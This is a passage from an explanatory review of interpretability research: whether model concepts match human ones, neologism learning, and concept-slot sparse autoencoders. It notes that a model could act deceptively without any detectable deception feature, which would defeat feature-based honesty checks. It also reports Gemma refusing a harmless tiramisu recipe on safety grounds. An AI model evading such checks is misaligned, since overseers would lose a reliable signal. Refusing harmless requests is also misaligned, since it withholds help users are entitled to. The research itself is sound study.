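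The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, extends this idea to the world in general. A container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but their exact positions soon stop mattering to anything outside the container. Predicting what the gas will do takes only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure. According to the hypothesis, most of the world is like this, so very different learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries. If that's right, many of a model's concepts should be ones that people already have or could easily learn.

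The main objection to the hypothesis is that a summary's usefulness depends on what the learner has to predict and how much it can compute. A chess engine that can check thousands of continuations may benefit from distinctions that don't help a person with ten minutes left to play. The hypothesis could therefore hold for concepts such as trees and temperature but not for the features that make an advanced system better than people.

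Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis* in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as models improve, their representations converge on a shared picture of the reality behind their data, even if one model learns from text and another from images. To test this, the researchers gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then checked how many of each item's nearest neighbours were the same in both. Better language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models.

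The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, however, and the researchers left open whether this reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. If each item had ten neighbours, that score would mean the two models shared fewer than two of them on average. Two models could also agree closely but differ from people in the same way. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the models divide the shared space into the same features.

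Hewitt and colleagues argue against a related view, that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow. They say that people can't make sense of adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a model fail, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap because they can do things we can't yet explain. The second argument is weaker than it looks because, as Schut and colleagues point out, superhuman play can come from raw computing power or new ways of using existing knowledge, as well as from knowledge that people lack. For example, a calculator does long division better than any person without using concepts that people lack.

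### Comparing human and model categories

A more direct approach is to compare how people and models sort the same things. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) used 1970s psychology experiments in which people had judged about a thousand items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They automatically grouped the models' embeddings of the same words and compared the groups with the human categories. The match was well above chance, and some small, older models did better than much larger ones.

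The models did worse on differences within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the distance between an item's embedding and its category's only weakly predicted such judgements. Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories on how compactly it summarises the items and how much detail it loses. The models' groups scored better than the human categories, and they concluded that models favour compression while people keep distinctions that are useful in context. But groups made from a model's embeddings have an advantage on this kind of score, because the grouping method is designed to put similar embeddings together.

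Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared choices instead of embeddings. They showed models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out, a task many people had already done with the same 1,854 objects. From 4.7 million answers, they worked out 66 dimensions that explained the models' choices. Most of the dimensions had easily named meanings, such as "animal" or "food", and many resembled those behind people's choices.

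These results suggest that models and people share broad categories but differ in the details, which is close to what Hewitt and colleagues expect of apparent matches. But both studies used models that are now out of date and everyday objects, where agreement should be easiest. The 66 dimensions also describe the models' answers, and a model could give answers that fit an "animal" dimension without having one internal feature for animals.

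### Features that mean nothing on their own

Even if every activation is a sum of feature directions, people might not be able to interpret each direction. Computer programs often count how many times they have repeated a step. A language model might keep a similar count while processing a single token, and one direction could represent it. But the count would correspond to nothing in the text the model reads or writes. A program that describes latents by examining the passages that activate them would find no pattern, or only a coincidental one. To name the feature correctly, someone would first have to understand the procedure that uses the count.

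A feature's name can also identify information that a model has without explaining how the model worked it out. For example, a latent that fires on Arabic text might respond to the alphabet alone or to grammar as well, and the name "Arabic" fits both.

A model may have knowledge that no feature represents. For example, AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because its search found better positions after the first. The preference is easy to observe, but there may be no single number inside the network that represents the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit, because a system can act on it without storing it as a separate item. Language models don't run AlphaZero's search, but they may well have habits that come from many small computations and aren't represented by any feature, so even a complete list of features would omit them.

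This matters most to anyone who hopes to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one. A latent that tracks deception would be useful whatever the rest of the model is like, but failing to find one would be weak evidence of honesty, because a model can behave deceptively without a feature for deception. Bacteria, similarly, behave as if they wanted to reproduce without representing that goal.

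### Adding words to a model's vocabulary

If a concept has no word, people can invent one. A neologism is a newly coined word, and neologism learning gives a language model a new word whose meaning comes from examples. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested it on Gemma 3 4B. The method works as follows:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary and start its embedding at that of an unrelated word, such as "single".
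2. Add a request to ordinary questions, such as "Give me a *blick* answer". (The word is made up here, and its spelling doesn't matter.)
3. Pair each question with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that doesn't.
4. Adjust the new token's embedding to favour the chosen answers, and leave the rest of the model alone.

Let *c* be the logarithm of how many times more likely the chosen answer has become compared with the original model, and let *r* be the same for the rejected answer. The loss is

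loss = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. The first term rewards a gap between the two answers, and the second stops the chosen answer from becoming less likely. With β = 0.2, for example, *c* = 5 and *r* = −5 give a loss of 0.44. If both answers become less likely, with *c* = −5 and *r* = −15, the gap is the same but the loss is 1.44.

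Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. The researchers trained words for seven concepts and measured how far each moved the model's answers from their usual style towards that of the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

They also asked the model what each word meant, although no training example had defined it. For the word trained on wrong answers, the model described answers with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful" content. To check such descriptions, they replaced the word in the prompt with its description and measured the gap again, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

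| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words on average (83% against 92%). However, the model had help writing them. It answered a questionnaire, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one prompt. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have based the description for "like" on how often that word appeared in the answers. Some of the descriptions may therefore come from the model's observed behaviour rather than from anything it could report about the word.

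Some synonyms made little sense to people. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". When they then asked the model for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37 to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that models, but not people, take to mean "brief".

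Some of the other odd synonyms may be left over from the starting word. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone". Plug-in evaluation can detect some of these leftovers. "Lone" closed only 1% of the gap for "like", though "precise" closed 48% of the gap for short answers.

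Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B with one new word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. When they asked about the second word, the model sometimes coined other words, such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple for everyone. Park and colleagues think the model probably failed to reproduce the new word because it had never seen that word in an answer. If so, the coined words were not names for the model's own concepts. An ordinary instruction produced more child-friendly answers than the new word did, closing 86% of the gap compared with 69%, so existing vocabulary was enough for that concept.

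Nearly all of these concepts came from people. In an experiment in the earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues instead used a model's own preferences. They had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, the model refused on safety grounds. This shows something about which answers Gemma scores as bad, but reading its lowest-scoring answers would have shown it too. The word also had a modest effect, with Gemma scoring its "extremely good" answers 3.8 out of 5 on average and its "extremely not good" answers 3.2.

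The most promising case is a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. This property is real, but people have little intuition for it. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples, and 67% of the time when it contained the new word. The word therefore captured something that was hard to convey by example, but people could learn very little from it about what makes Gemini assign a high probability to an answer.

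In each case, someone had to be able to pick out examples of the concept before training a word for it, so neologism learning can only name a concept that has already been found another way. A latent that fires on an unfamiliar pattern could supply the examples. Natural language autoencoders, by contrast, describe activations in existing words.

### Reserving latents for listed concepts

The other remedy is to choose the concepts first, then train an SAE to represent them. *Concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and colleagues introduced for images in 2020, have a built-in list of labelled concepts. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and puts the list in the SAE, as Härle and colleagues did with their guided SAE.

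Yang and colleagues invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, and trained GPT-2 on their biographies. Their SAE has six reserved latents, called slots, one for each of these attributes, and 10,000 free ones. They first trained it only to reconstruct activations, then added three terms to the loss:

- The first makes the right slot the most active, so that a question about where someone studied activates "university".
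- The second penalises any correlation between the slots and the free latents.
- The third trains the slots to help predict the answer.

In a middle layer, the right slot was the most active for every test question with familiar wording and for 91% of questions with new wording. The researchers then added another slot's direction to the activation to see whether GPT-2 would answer a different question about the same person. When they added the "major" slot's direction to a question about where Thomas Heath Stafford went to college, the model answered "Dance", his major.

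The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 94.8% for these swaps, but its main results table gives 84.7%. The lower figure fits the paper's error analysis, which counts 154 failures among 1,000 swaps. Most of the failures were near misses, such as naming the wrong university. The success rate also depended on the strength of the swap, falling to 54% at half the best strength and 23% at five times the best.

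Without the second loss term, the right slot was still the most active for 69% of questions in new wordings, but swaps succeeded only 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the failed swaps to information leaking into the free latents. A slot can therefore have the right name and activate on the right questions while the model's answer depends mostly on something else.

Swaps also usually failed on harder questions. In a test with 20 kinds of relationship and questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", the right slot was the most active at every step, but only 7.9% of swaps worked, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues think this is because the answer depends on information spread across many earlier tokens, while the swap changes only one position. In a test with 91 relations from a real database, the right slot came first for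 76% of new questions, compared with the 1% expected by chance, so longer lists seem feasible.

A supplied list solves the naming problem because each latent has its name before training begins. No one has to guess the name from ten passages, and "employer" is assigned to the same latent in every training run. But as with the guided SAE, the match between latent and concept comes from the labels, so it may not reflect how GPT-2 itself represents the concept.

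The method also cannot show that the list is complete. The free latents represent whatever the slots leave out, so the reconstruction can be accurate however many concepts are missing from the list. The accuracy tests don't help, because every question in them is about something on the list. The test would have to assign a question about a person's favourite food to one of the six slots, because it has no option for "none of these".

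In the biography experiment, the researchers could be confident that the list covered the facts because they had generated the facts from it. Nobody has such a list for a model trained on ordinary text. Researchers could remove the free latents and measure how much worse the model's predictions become, which would show roughly how much the named concepts leave out, but not what is missing. For example, a list by chess experts might account for most of AlphaZero's moves and still omit the idea behind that bishop move.
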